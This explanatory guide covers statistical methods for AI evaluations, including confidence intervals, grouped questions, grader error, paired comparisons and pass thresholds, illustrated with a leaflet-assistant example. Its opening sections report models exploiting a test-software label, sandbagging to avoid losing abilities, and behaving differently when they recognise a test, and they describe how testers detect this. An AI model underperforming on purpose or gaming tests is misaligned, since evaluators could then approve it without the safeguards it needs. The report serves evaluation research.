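Some faults in a test help the system being tested. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target, without being told how many did. The transcripts showed that some versions from earlier in Astra's development had worked out that exactly one did, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. Astra itself scored 0% on it, so nobody would have suspected this fault from the final score alone.

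### When the system holds back or recognises the test

Some models deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who trusts the low score may approve a model that needs stronger safeguards. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities that would serve a long-term goal.

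To detect sandbagging, testers can give a model the same questions under two conditions. In one, they include information that a high score will have a consequence the model might try to avoid, such as the removal of an ability. In the other, they give it no such reason to do badly. If the score is lower in the first condition by more than chance would explain, the model is probably underperforming on purpose, and its reasoning may confirm this.

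GPT-5.5 passed a test of this kind. OpenAI's system card reports that the model answered 99.6% of Apollo's questions correctly even when it had an incentive to score below 50%. But with that incentive, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% without the incentive. The model may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it suspected a test.

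Going by the published figures, even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, it would still have answered about 99.2% of those samples correctly. So it did not hold back there either. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Awareness of being tested is most damaging to evaluations of behaviour, such as tests of honesty or rule-following, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. It may also take fewer precautions if it believes that nothing in the test is real. Evaluators usually have a language model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The results depend on the configuration. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6%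 at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest setting was 27.7%.

A falling rate could mean that the model is less aware of being tested, or that its awareness is "less visible to evaluators", as Apollo warned about GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI researchers found that some models reason so elaborately about how they will be judged that it is hard to tell whether they believe they are in a test.

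If sandbagging is confirmed, the evaluator needs to run the evaluation again with better elicitation. Until then, the evaluator can report the score only as a lower bound, because the model can do better. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of such deception (Apollo Research, 2026).

Nobody knows how a model that was aware of being tested would have behaved without that awareness, so no formula can correct its score. The evaluator can still report how often the awareness appeared, overall and in each condition, and recalculate the result without the affected runs. OpenAI did this when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with two models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model had voiced any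 suspicion of a test, so voiced suspicion does not seem to explain Astra's better result.

Sometimes too many runs are affected for that. Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026 and declined to give any formal assessment. According to a forum post by Ivanov, the model's awareness of being tested was one of the reasons.

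## Calculating the confidence interval

After the seven repeated questions, the leaflet assistant has 321 correct answers out of 400. Another 400 questions, written just as carefully, would have given a different count, and the same questions might too if asked next week. A confidence interval shows roughly how large such differences could be. The calculation is easiest to follow if we start with the seller's original score of 332 out of 400, or 83%, and add the corrections afterwards.

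The evaluator first has to decide what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and shows that each needs its own interval. Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 400 questions, so the only uncertainty comes from the assistant's answers, which can vary between attempts. If the assistant always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 83%, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain because it also covers questions outside the benchmark.

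Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right target. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose full list of questions is public. The leaflet buyer, however, needs generalized accuracy.

### The simple standard error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, explains how to apply the standard statistics of experiments to AI evaluations, and much of the later work builds on it. It treats the questions as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar questions.

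Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the assistant would get a share p of the whole population right, the average value of an answer is p. The average of its square is also p, because squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so here it is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

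SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true score p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed score in its place. For the leaflet test, this gives a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/400), or 1.88 percentage points. With a few hundred answers, measured scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true score, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 83% plus or minus 3.7 points (1.96 × 1.88), or 79.3% to 86.7%.

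This formula works only for items scored as right or wrong. If items can receive fractional scores, the evaluator should divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. Miller found that Meta had used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too in its Llama 3 report, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

The 95% is the share of intervals the method produces that would contain the true value over many repetitions. ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions. This is slightly too optimistic because the repeat would have chance error of its own, and its score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

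### Small samples and perfect scores

Suppose the assistant got all 20 questions about kidney warnings right. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to establish that the assistant's true accuracy is 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of from the score. With z = 1.96, its limits are

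(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 is 84% to 100%. ISED's range of 74% to 89% for 83 correct out of 100 matches the Wilson interval, while the simpler normal approximation would give 76% to 90%. For 332 correct out of 400, also 83%, the two methods differ by about 0.3 percentage points at each end.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often simple intervals based on the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contain the true value. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that started by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

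The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so many were near the ends of the scale, where the simple formula is weakest. The Bayesian methods also had an advantage, since the simulated data came from the same distributions that those methods assume. In further tests where those assumptions were wrong, the Bayesian methods still generally did at least as well as the simple formula. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the simple formula becomes safe. Right-or-wrong items have little need for such a cutoff, because standard software calculates the Wilson interval in one line and it is no worse than the simple formula for large samples.

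### Questions about the same leaflet

All these formulas assume that the answers are independent. But the leaflet test has five questions on each of 80 leaflets, and a badly laid out leaflet may cause several wrong answers. A fifth question on the same leaflet then adds less information than a question on a new one.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers about the same leaflet are no more alike than answers about different leaflets, and 1 if all five answers about a leaflet are always right or wrong together. With m questions per group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

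design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the variance rises 2.2-fold, and the 400 questions give as much precision as about 182 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 3.7 to 5.5 points, and the interval becomes 77.5% to 88.5%. With one question on each of 400 different leaflets, the margin would have stayed at 3.7 points.

The evaluator can also calculate the grouped standard error directly from the results, without estimating ρ. At 83% accuracy, a leaflet's five questions produce 4.15 correct answers on average. The evaluator finds how far each of the 80 leaflets is from that average. A leaflet with five correct answers is 0.85 above it, and one with a single correct answer is 3.15 below. The evaluator then squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root of the sum and divides by 400. This is a simpler form of Miller's clustered standard error.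 The squares would add up to about 56 if the wrong answers were scattered at random, but with ρ at 0.3 they add up to about 124, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

The adjustment can be much larger than this. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by 10% on one reading test and 88% on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, which means the test is only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

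Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. When a small mathematics model answered one problem from each of 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary intervals stayed about the same width, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

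Qiu estimated ρ from a separate pilot and used it to predict the growth in standard deviation. The textbook formula predicted 2.77-fold growth, but the measured growth was 3.52-fold. The prediction was low mostly because the formula doesn't account for the 100-template draws using up a large share of a small pool, which makes such draws resemble each other. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49. The leaflet test drew only 80 of the buyer's 1,200 leaflets, so the same correction would narrow its interval by less than 4%.

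A test with very few groups cannot show how much groups differ. If all 400 leaflet questions came from four leaflets and ρ were still 0.3, they would be worth about 13 independent questions, and four leaflets would be too few to estimate ρ well. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two software projects and calculated intervals by resampling whole projects. Those intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and when the tasks all came from one project, they never contained it. Ordinary intervals widened using a ρ taken from other systems' results contained the true score about 95% of the time.

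### Adding the grader's errors

Correcting for the grader's mistakes lowers the result from 83% to 80.8%. The correction involves dividing by 0.78 (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the margin must also be divided by 0.78. This widens the margin from 5.5 to 7.0 points and gives an interval of about 74% to 88%.

That still treats the grader's two error rates as exact, although the pharmacists estimated them from 200 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Writing t for the corrected score and J for the 0.78, an approximate standard error that includes this uncertainty is

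SE(t) = √(SE(score)² + t² × SE(sensitivity)² + (1 − t)² × SE(specificity)²) / J

The margin rises to 7.8 points. (The formula treats the marked answers as a separate sample. Here they came from the same 400, so the result is only a rough guide.)

| What the calculation includes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 independent questions | 83% | 79.3% to 86.7% |
| Grouping by leaflet | 83% | 77.5% to 88.5% |
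| Grouping and grader correction, error rates taken as exact | 80.8% | 73.8% to 87.8% |
| Grouping and grader correction, error rates uncertain | 80.8% | 73.0% to 88.5% |
| Grouping, with pharmacists marking every answer | 80.25% | 74.5% to 86.0% |

The last row is the buyer's best result. Having the pharmacists mark the remaining 150 answers narrowed the interval by about a quarter without adding any questions.

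### Asking each question several times

The variance of an answer has two parts. Questions differ in difficulty, and the assistant may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Wang calls the resulting errors data noise and prediction noise. If B is the variance between questions, W is the average variance within a question, and the assistant answers each of n independent questions K times, then

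SE = √((B + W/K)/n)

Extra attempts reduce only W. The evaluator estimates W by calculating c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)) for each question, where c of the K attempts are correct, and averaging the results. For example, a question with four correct attempts out of five has a value of 0.2.

In the leaflet test, B and W add up to 0.1411. If a third of that is within questions, five attempts at each question reduce the margin from 3.7 to 3.2 points. When the calculation accounts for the grouping of questions by leaflet, the margin falls only from 5.5 to 5.1 points, because more attempts don't reduce the differences between leaflets. Adding another 80 leaflets would reduce it to 3.9 points and require 400 extra answers, compared with 1,600 for the repeated attempts.

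Treating the resulting 2,000 answers as independent would be a serious mistake, because it would make the margin seem to be only 1.6 points. The evaluator should average the five attempts at each question and calculate the standard error from those averages, accounting for the grouping.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. Take a set of true-or-false questions on which the assistant's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the assistant gets each question either always right or always wrong, so W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating the run no longer improves precision. Similarly, Wang found that total noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, was similar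 at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, although its two parts differed.

Some evaluators calculate their intervals only from the differences between runs. For a single run of the leaflet test, this would give a margin of 2.1 points, which is right for benchmark accuracy but too small for generalized accuracy.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this problem on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

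### Comparing two systems on the same questions

The seller now offers a newer version of the assistant. The same grader passes 340 of its answers, or 85%, compared with 332 for the old version.

| | Old version correct | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version correct | 316 | 24 |
| New version wrong | 16 | 44 |

An unpaired comparison does not use the table. It combines the two standard errors into √(1.88² + 1.79²) = 2.59 points, which gives a gain of 2 points, plus or minus 5.1.

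This overstates the uncertainty, because both versions answered the same questions and an unusually easy set would have helped both. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is +1 for the 24 questions that only the new version got right, −1 for the 16 that only the old version got right, and 0 for the rest. The average squared difference is 40/400, or 0.1. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.02², leaves a variance of 0.0996. The standard error is √(0.0996/400), or 1.58 points, and the margin of error is 3.1 points.

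The gain could therefore be anything from −1.1 to +5.1 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the 40 questions on which the versions differ, gives a similar result. If the versions were equally good, those questions would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. Both calculations ignore the grouping by leaflet, which the evaluator can include by applying the clustered formula to the differences.

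Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two systems differ, because they ignore pairing. ISED warns that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not be distinguishable if their intervals overlap. With 400 questions, those intervals do overlap. But if the better system got 18 questions right that the other missed, and missed 2 that the other got right, the paired difference would be 4 points plus or minus 2.2, which is clear evidence that the systems differ. Readers cannot calculate this from the two overall scores, so evaluators should publish per-question results where it is safe.

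Wang made paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many evaluations. When each model answers every question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. A reader can therefore roughly estimate the paired margin from the headline scores alone. For the leaflet versions, this estimate is 3.7 points, close to the calculated 3.1.

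Wang also found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing cancels much of the effect of difficulty but not the randomness in the two sets of answers. Repeated attempts therefore help a comparison much more than they help a single score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models needed an 11-point gap for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Pairing reduced the required gap to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from evaluations that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the calculations don't include grouping.

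If the new leaflet version has the same within-question variance as the old one, five attempts by each would cut the margin from 3.1 to about 1.5 points. A gain that stayed at 2 points would then exceed the margin.

The evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions are needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about 7.85 × V/d² independent questions, where V is the variance of the differences. Detecting a 2-point gain between the leaflet versions would take about 1,950 questions with one attempt each, or about 480 with five attempts each. Miller's example gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but it uses a variance of 1/9. The stated inputs give a variance of 1/12, so the answer should be about 727.

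### Prompts and graders

So far the uncertainty has come from the questions, the answers and the grader's measured error rates. A different prompt or another grading model might also have changed the score. Messing estimates these sources from a small pilot that tries several prompts and graders. In its simplest form, the variance of the score is

item variance/n + prompt variance/P + grader variance/G

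for n items, P prompts and G graders. Adding items reduces only the first term. An ordinary interval based on one prompt and one grader therefore closes in on the score that this particular combination would give, which may differ from the average over other reasonable choices. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, ordinary 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but only 78% contained the target with 2,000.

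The first version of the paper, from April 2026, found that ordinary standard errors were 57% too small on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and 43% too small on a safety classification task. The range of 40% to 60% that other researchers quote comes from these figures. A November revision changed the estimate to 53% to 70%, so the correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide as the ordinary ones.

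These numbers do not apply to every evaluation. The MMLU figure includes variation from the choice of both prompt and model, but the choice of model is irrelevant to a claim about one named product. The leaflet assistant has a fixed system prompt and the pharmacists have replaced the grader, so its interval needs no term for either the prompt or the grader. The interval should allow for differences in how customers word their questions, which the seller could sample by rewording some of the items. A leaderboard that presents its scores as a model's general ability has to account for much more variation, because its readers will use other prompts and harnesses.

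Comparisons are also less reliable if graders favour different systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 scores on a scale of 0 to 5 from nine grading models. With a single grader and 30 items, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points before the gap exceeded chance. With unlimited items, the required gap would still have been 0.40 to 1.09 points, because adding items does not remove one grader's preference for a particular system. The median of 60 improvements that Anand found in published papers was 0.28 points.

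Three of the nine graders, including a deliberately weak one, were in the study only to explore how graders differ. With the six current models alone, scores on most item sets were much more reliable. Asking a grader to choose the better of two answers almost removed the problem, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Evaluators who use this method need to show each pair in both orders.

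### Resampling and mixed models

For complicated metrics, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the results. For the leaflet test, a program would pick 80 leaflets at random from the 80 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all five answers for each. It would calculate the score, repeat the process 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Picking individual questions instead of whole leaflets would ignore the grouping of answers by leaflet and make the interval too narrow.

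Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since the formulas give the same answer. It is more useful for a metric such as pass^k or a ratio of two scores, but it does not correct for a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in the same situations as intervals from the simple formula, and also for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

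An evaluator could check any of these methods by repeatedly comparing two independent sets of answers from the leaflet assistant, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026) made this kind of comparison in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero much more than 5% of the time, the calculation would be missing some of the variation.

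Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each system has an ability and each question a difficulty, and

log(chance of success / chance of failure) = ability − difficulty

The model treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider population, usually with a normal distribution. Evaluators can add terms for groups such as leaflets. Fitting the model to the results for all the systems and questions together uses more of the information in them than calculating separate averages does.

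NIST's researchers tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated accuracies were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.

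The difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a dataset. On GPQA-Diamond, they had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels are unreliable.

The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. One assistant answered each of the 400 leaflet questions once, which is too little data to separate a question's difficulty from luck. The clustered formula is enough for the buyer. A mixed model would be more useful to a laboratory that tests twenty assistants on the same questions.

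### Many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, almost two pairs would look significantly different on average.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The evaluator sorts the p-values (the chance of a gap at least this large if the systems were equal) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on, until one fails and the evaluator stops. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant, which suits a first search through many results.

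*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which introduces a free software library for these calculations, applied Holm's method to nine models' published MMLU scores. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant when tested separately but not after correction. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests because the results for individual questions were not public, and paired tests might have confirmed some of those gaps.

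Choosing the best of several attempts has a similar effect. Suppose the seller tests ten equally good versions of the assistant on the same 400 questions and reports only the highest score. Variation in the answers alone would put that score about 1.7 points above the average of the ten, and the usual interval doesn't account for this selection. Messing cites a study that found Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. The seller should report how many versions it tried and retest the chosen one on new questions.

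### Errors that no interval covers

Questions that combine two parts of a leaflet make up a larger share of what the buyer's customers ask than of the test. With the customers' mix of questions, the assistant's expected accuracy was 72%, which is below the entire interval of 77.5% to 88.5%. The interval was calculated correctly, but it describes questions like those in the test, and the claim is about a different set. Messing makes the same point about toxicity tests, saying the results of one that leaves out coded hate speech would be "precise and incomplete".

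Contamination also moves the score without widening the interval. If 40 of the 400 questions had leaked and the assistant got all of them right, it would have answered only 292 of the other 360 correctly, or 81.1%. The simple interval of 79.3% to 86.7% contains that figure. With 4,000 questions and the same share of leaks, the interval would narrow to between 81.8% and 84.2% and exclude 81.1%, so the larger sample would make the report more misleading.

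Poor elicitation usually has the opposite effect, lowering the score. AISI's strongest models could handle much longer tasks with a higher token limit, and no interval calculated at the lower limit would have shown that. Evaluators sometimes add a few points to the margin to be safe, but this treats the error as equally likely in either direction. It is better to state which way each known problem probably moved the score and, if another test can measure it, by how much.

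## Setting a threshold and deciding whether it has been met

With the pharmacists marking every answer, the leaflet assistant scores 80.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.5% to 86.0%. The buyer requires 80%. The seller calls this a pass, but the buyer is unsure. To decide, they need to know how the 80% threshold was chosen and how much uncertainty a pass allows.

### Four things called a threshold

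Evaluators use the word "threshold" for four different things.

The smallest threshold is the pass mark for a single item. If the pharmacists graded each answer from 0 to 5 and counted 4 or more as correct, lowering the pass mark to 3 would raise the score without any change in the assistant.

A classifier's cut-off is a setting inside the system. Suppose the assistant declines a message when a small model estimates a more than 50% chance that the message asks for a diagnosis. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would make the assistant decline more messages, so it would miss fewer requests for a diagnosis but usually turn away more customers who weren't asking for one. The seller should choose the cut-off using messages that are not in the test.

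The buyer's 80% is a required score for an evaluation. A suite can have a required score for each part or a single one for the combined result. The buyer's three tests should each have their own.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe it in words, for example as the ability to replace a scarce weapons expert. A higher score indicates a more dangerous ability, so the more serious mistake is to decide that a model is below the threshold when it isn't.

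### Where the 80% could come from

One source for a threshold is a human baseline, which OpenAI used for its biology laboratory questions. For the leaflet test, pharmacists could answer the same kind of questions with the same leaflets and time limit. Their score would also have a margin of error. If they scored 80% on 100 questions, the margin would be almost eight points, and the comparison with the assistant has to include it.

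The buyer could instead derive the threshold from the harm it will tolerate. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a month, one wrong answer in 500 leads someone to take a harmful dose, and the buyer will accept at most four such cases a month. That allows 2,000 wrong answers, or 20%, so the threshold is 80% accuracy. But the one-in-500 rate is probably a guess, and if the true rate were one in 250, the threshold would be 90%.

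Examination boards often set pass marks by expert judgement, and the best-known procedure is the Angoff method. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate answers each question correctly. The average of the estimates is the pass mark. If the pharmacists' estimates averaged 83% for the 360 single-fact questions and 53% for the 40 that combine two parts of a leaflet, the pass mark would be 320 correct answers, or 80%. A second panel would give a somewhat different number, so the report should include the spread of the estimates. The method works less well for AI systems than for people, because the experts picture a person, and language models quite often get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, which people rarely do.

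The last common source of a threshold is an existing product. If the buyer's telephone line answers 76% of such questions correctly, the buyer might ask only that the assistant be no worse. Finding no significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small test can miss a large difference. Kaplan, who measures whether a model's behaviour has drifted after an update, states how large a change the test could have missed when it detects none, and uses limits fixed in advance to decide whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The paired comparison of the two leaflet versions gave a gain of 2 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.1. If the buyer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, the new version would have met the requirement, even though the test did not show it to be better.

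The four methods can give very different numbers, and no statistic can determine which one to use. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by the JCGM and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is the standard guide for physical measurements. It describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions". Readers can judge the decision only if the report records it.

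| Entry | Leaflet test |
|---|---|
| Value | 80% of questions answered correctly |
| Reason | At most four harmful doses a month, assuming one per 500 wrong answers |
| Set by | The buyer's head pharmacist |
| Date | 4 May 2026 |
| Fixed before anyone saw the results? | Yes, in the request that the buyer sent to sellers |
| Rule for handling uncertainty | None |

The date matters because anyone who has seen a score of 83% can find a respectable argument for a threshold of 80%, and would have found one for 75% if the score had been 77%. The last entry caused the present dispute.

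### Decision rules and guard bands

A decision rule sets out how the uncertainty of a measurement affects the verdict. Under OIML's guide, laboratories should establish and state the rule before they compare a result with a requirement. The guide also distinguishes between a tolerance limit and an acceptance limit, which the leaflet contract treats as the same number. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, which nobody can observe. The acceptance limit is the measured value that counts as a pass. The buyer cares about a true accuracy of 80%, but the measured score needed to demonstrate it may be higher.

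Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, and 80.25% passes. The guide also calls this "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. When a measured value is very close to the limit, the chance that the verdict is wrong can be as high as 50%. Laboratories that use this rule therefore usually also cap the uncertainty. In one example from the verification of measuring instruments, twice the standard error may be no more than a third of the permitted error.

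The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that is not good enough, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. A guard band, a gap between the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit, reduces one of these risks and increases the other. With a band of two standard errors, the chance that an accepted system falls short is at most 2.3%, assuming normally distributed errors.

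For a 5% risk, a band of 1.645 standard errors is enough. A leaflet assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would have a standard error of 2.97 points, after accounting for the grouping of questions by leaflet. This makes the band 4.9 points wide, so the assistant needs about 85%, or 340 correct answers, to pass.

The band can also go on the other side of the threshold. In the guide's example, police measure speed with a radar that has a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Likewise, a buyer who wanted strong evidence before cancelling a contract could fail the assistant only if it scored below about 75%.

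The table shows roughly how often an assistant would pass the 400-question test under each rule.

| True accuracy | Passes at 75% or more | Passes at 80% or more | Passes at 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 6% | under 1% |
| 78% | 84% | 26% | 1% |
| 80% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 83% | over 99% | 86% | 24% |
| 88% | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

The strict rule protects the buyer well, but it rejects three out of four assistants whose true accuracy is 83%. The number of wrong decisions also depends on what sellers offer. Simple acceptance would almost never fail if every product had a true accuracy of either 60% or 95%, but it does badly when most products are close to 80%.

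The leaflet assistant's score of 80.25% does not show whether the assistant meets the requirement, so the verdict should be "inconclusive". The buyer can pay for more test questions, use the assistant only with a pharmacist checking each answer, or decline to buy. Since the contract had no decision rule, the seller can fairly complain if the buyer now insists on 85%. They should agree on a rule before the next test.

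A guard band allows only for chance. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every important systematic error it knows about. Nobody has corrected the leaflet test's score for its mix of questions, so even a pass at 85% would not show how well the assistant performs with customers.

### How many questions a decision needs

Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 83%, and the buyer wants a test that would usually show it to be above 80%. The pass mark has to be 1.645 standard errors above 80%, so that a borderline assistant passes only 5% of the time. For the better assistant to pass 80% of the time, its true accuracy has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the pass mark. With p₀ as the requirement and p₁ as the true accuracy, the number of independent questions is

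n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For 80% and 83%, this gives about 1,050 questions. With five questions per leaflet and the design effect of 2.2, it rises to about 2,300, or nearly six times the existing test. (The figure falls to roughly 1,800 if the calculation allows for the sample covering a large share of the buyer's 1,200 leaflets.)

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far the assistant's true accuracy is above the requirement. Testing an assistant with a true accuracy of 81% would take about 9,800 independent questions, while testing one at 88% would take only about 140, or 300 with the grouping. The existing 400 questions are enough to show that a clearly better assistant meets the requirement. Improving the assistant may therefore cost the seller less than proving that a marginal one meets it.

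A suite that requires a product to pass several tests needs more questions in each test than a single test would, because a good product is more likely to fail one by chance. If a good product has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 51% chance of passing all three.

The evaluator should fix the number of questions before starting. If a seller adds 100 questions at a time and stops at the first pass, a borderline product has many chances to pass by luck, and the risk of a false pass rises above 5%. Anyone who wants to check the results before the end needs a sequential test, which sets stricter limits for each check.

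### When failures are rare

A requirement for average accuracy does little to prevent rare, serious errors, such as a dose ten times too high. Suppose the pharmacists found none of these in the 400 answers. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, no failures in 300 independent trials supports a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

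For 400 answers, the limit is 0.75%. At that rate, 10,000 questions a month could produce 75 answers with tenfold overdoses. Even if only one in ten of these led to harm, that would exceed the four cases a month the buyer tolerates. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials supports only a rate below 1.6%.

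The trials also have to be independent. In two of the tests that Kaplan uses, the model gets 30 questions in six wordings each, and each question counts as one unit in the statistics because answers to different wordings resemble each other. If none of the 180 answers were a failure, counting them as independent would give a limit of 1.7%, while counting only the 30 questions would give about 10%. Safety tests that report thousands of attack attempts often have the same weakness, since many attempts may be variations on a few ideas.

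### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

Pharmacists can't mark 30,000 answers, so the seller will want to use a model grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked out how to make a pass-or-fail decision with such a grader in *Noisy but Valid*. They assume that the system fails too often and certify it only if the evidence rejects that assumption. People mark a small sample to estimate the grader's error rates, and the grader alone marks a much larger one.

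Let α be the highest tolerable failure rate, T the share of wrong answers that the grader fails, and F the share of correct answers that it also fails. If the system's true failure rate were exactly α, the grader would on average fail a share

α′ = F + (T − F)α

of its answers. For the leaflet test, α is 20%, T is 80% and F is 2%, so α′ is 17.6%. The cut-off has to be lower than this to allow for chance in both samples:

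cut-off = α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/N + α²T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/n₀)

Here N is the number of answers that only the grader marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-marked sample. Suppose the pharmacists marked 50 of the first 250 answers wrong and 200 correct, and the seller then adds 10,000 new answers.

| Evidence | Pass requires | Equivalent true accuracy |
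|---|---|---|
| 250 human-marked answers only | Pharmacists fail under 15.8% | 84.2% |
| Those 250 plus 10,000 graded by the model | Grader fails under 15.2% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 graded by the model, with T and F known exactly | Grader fails under 17.0% | 80.8% |

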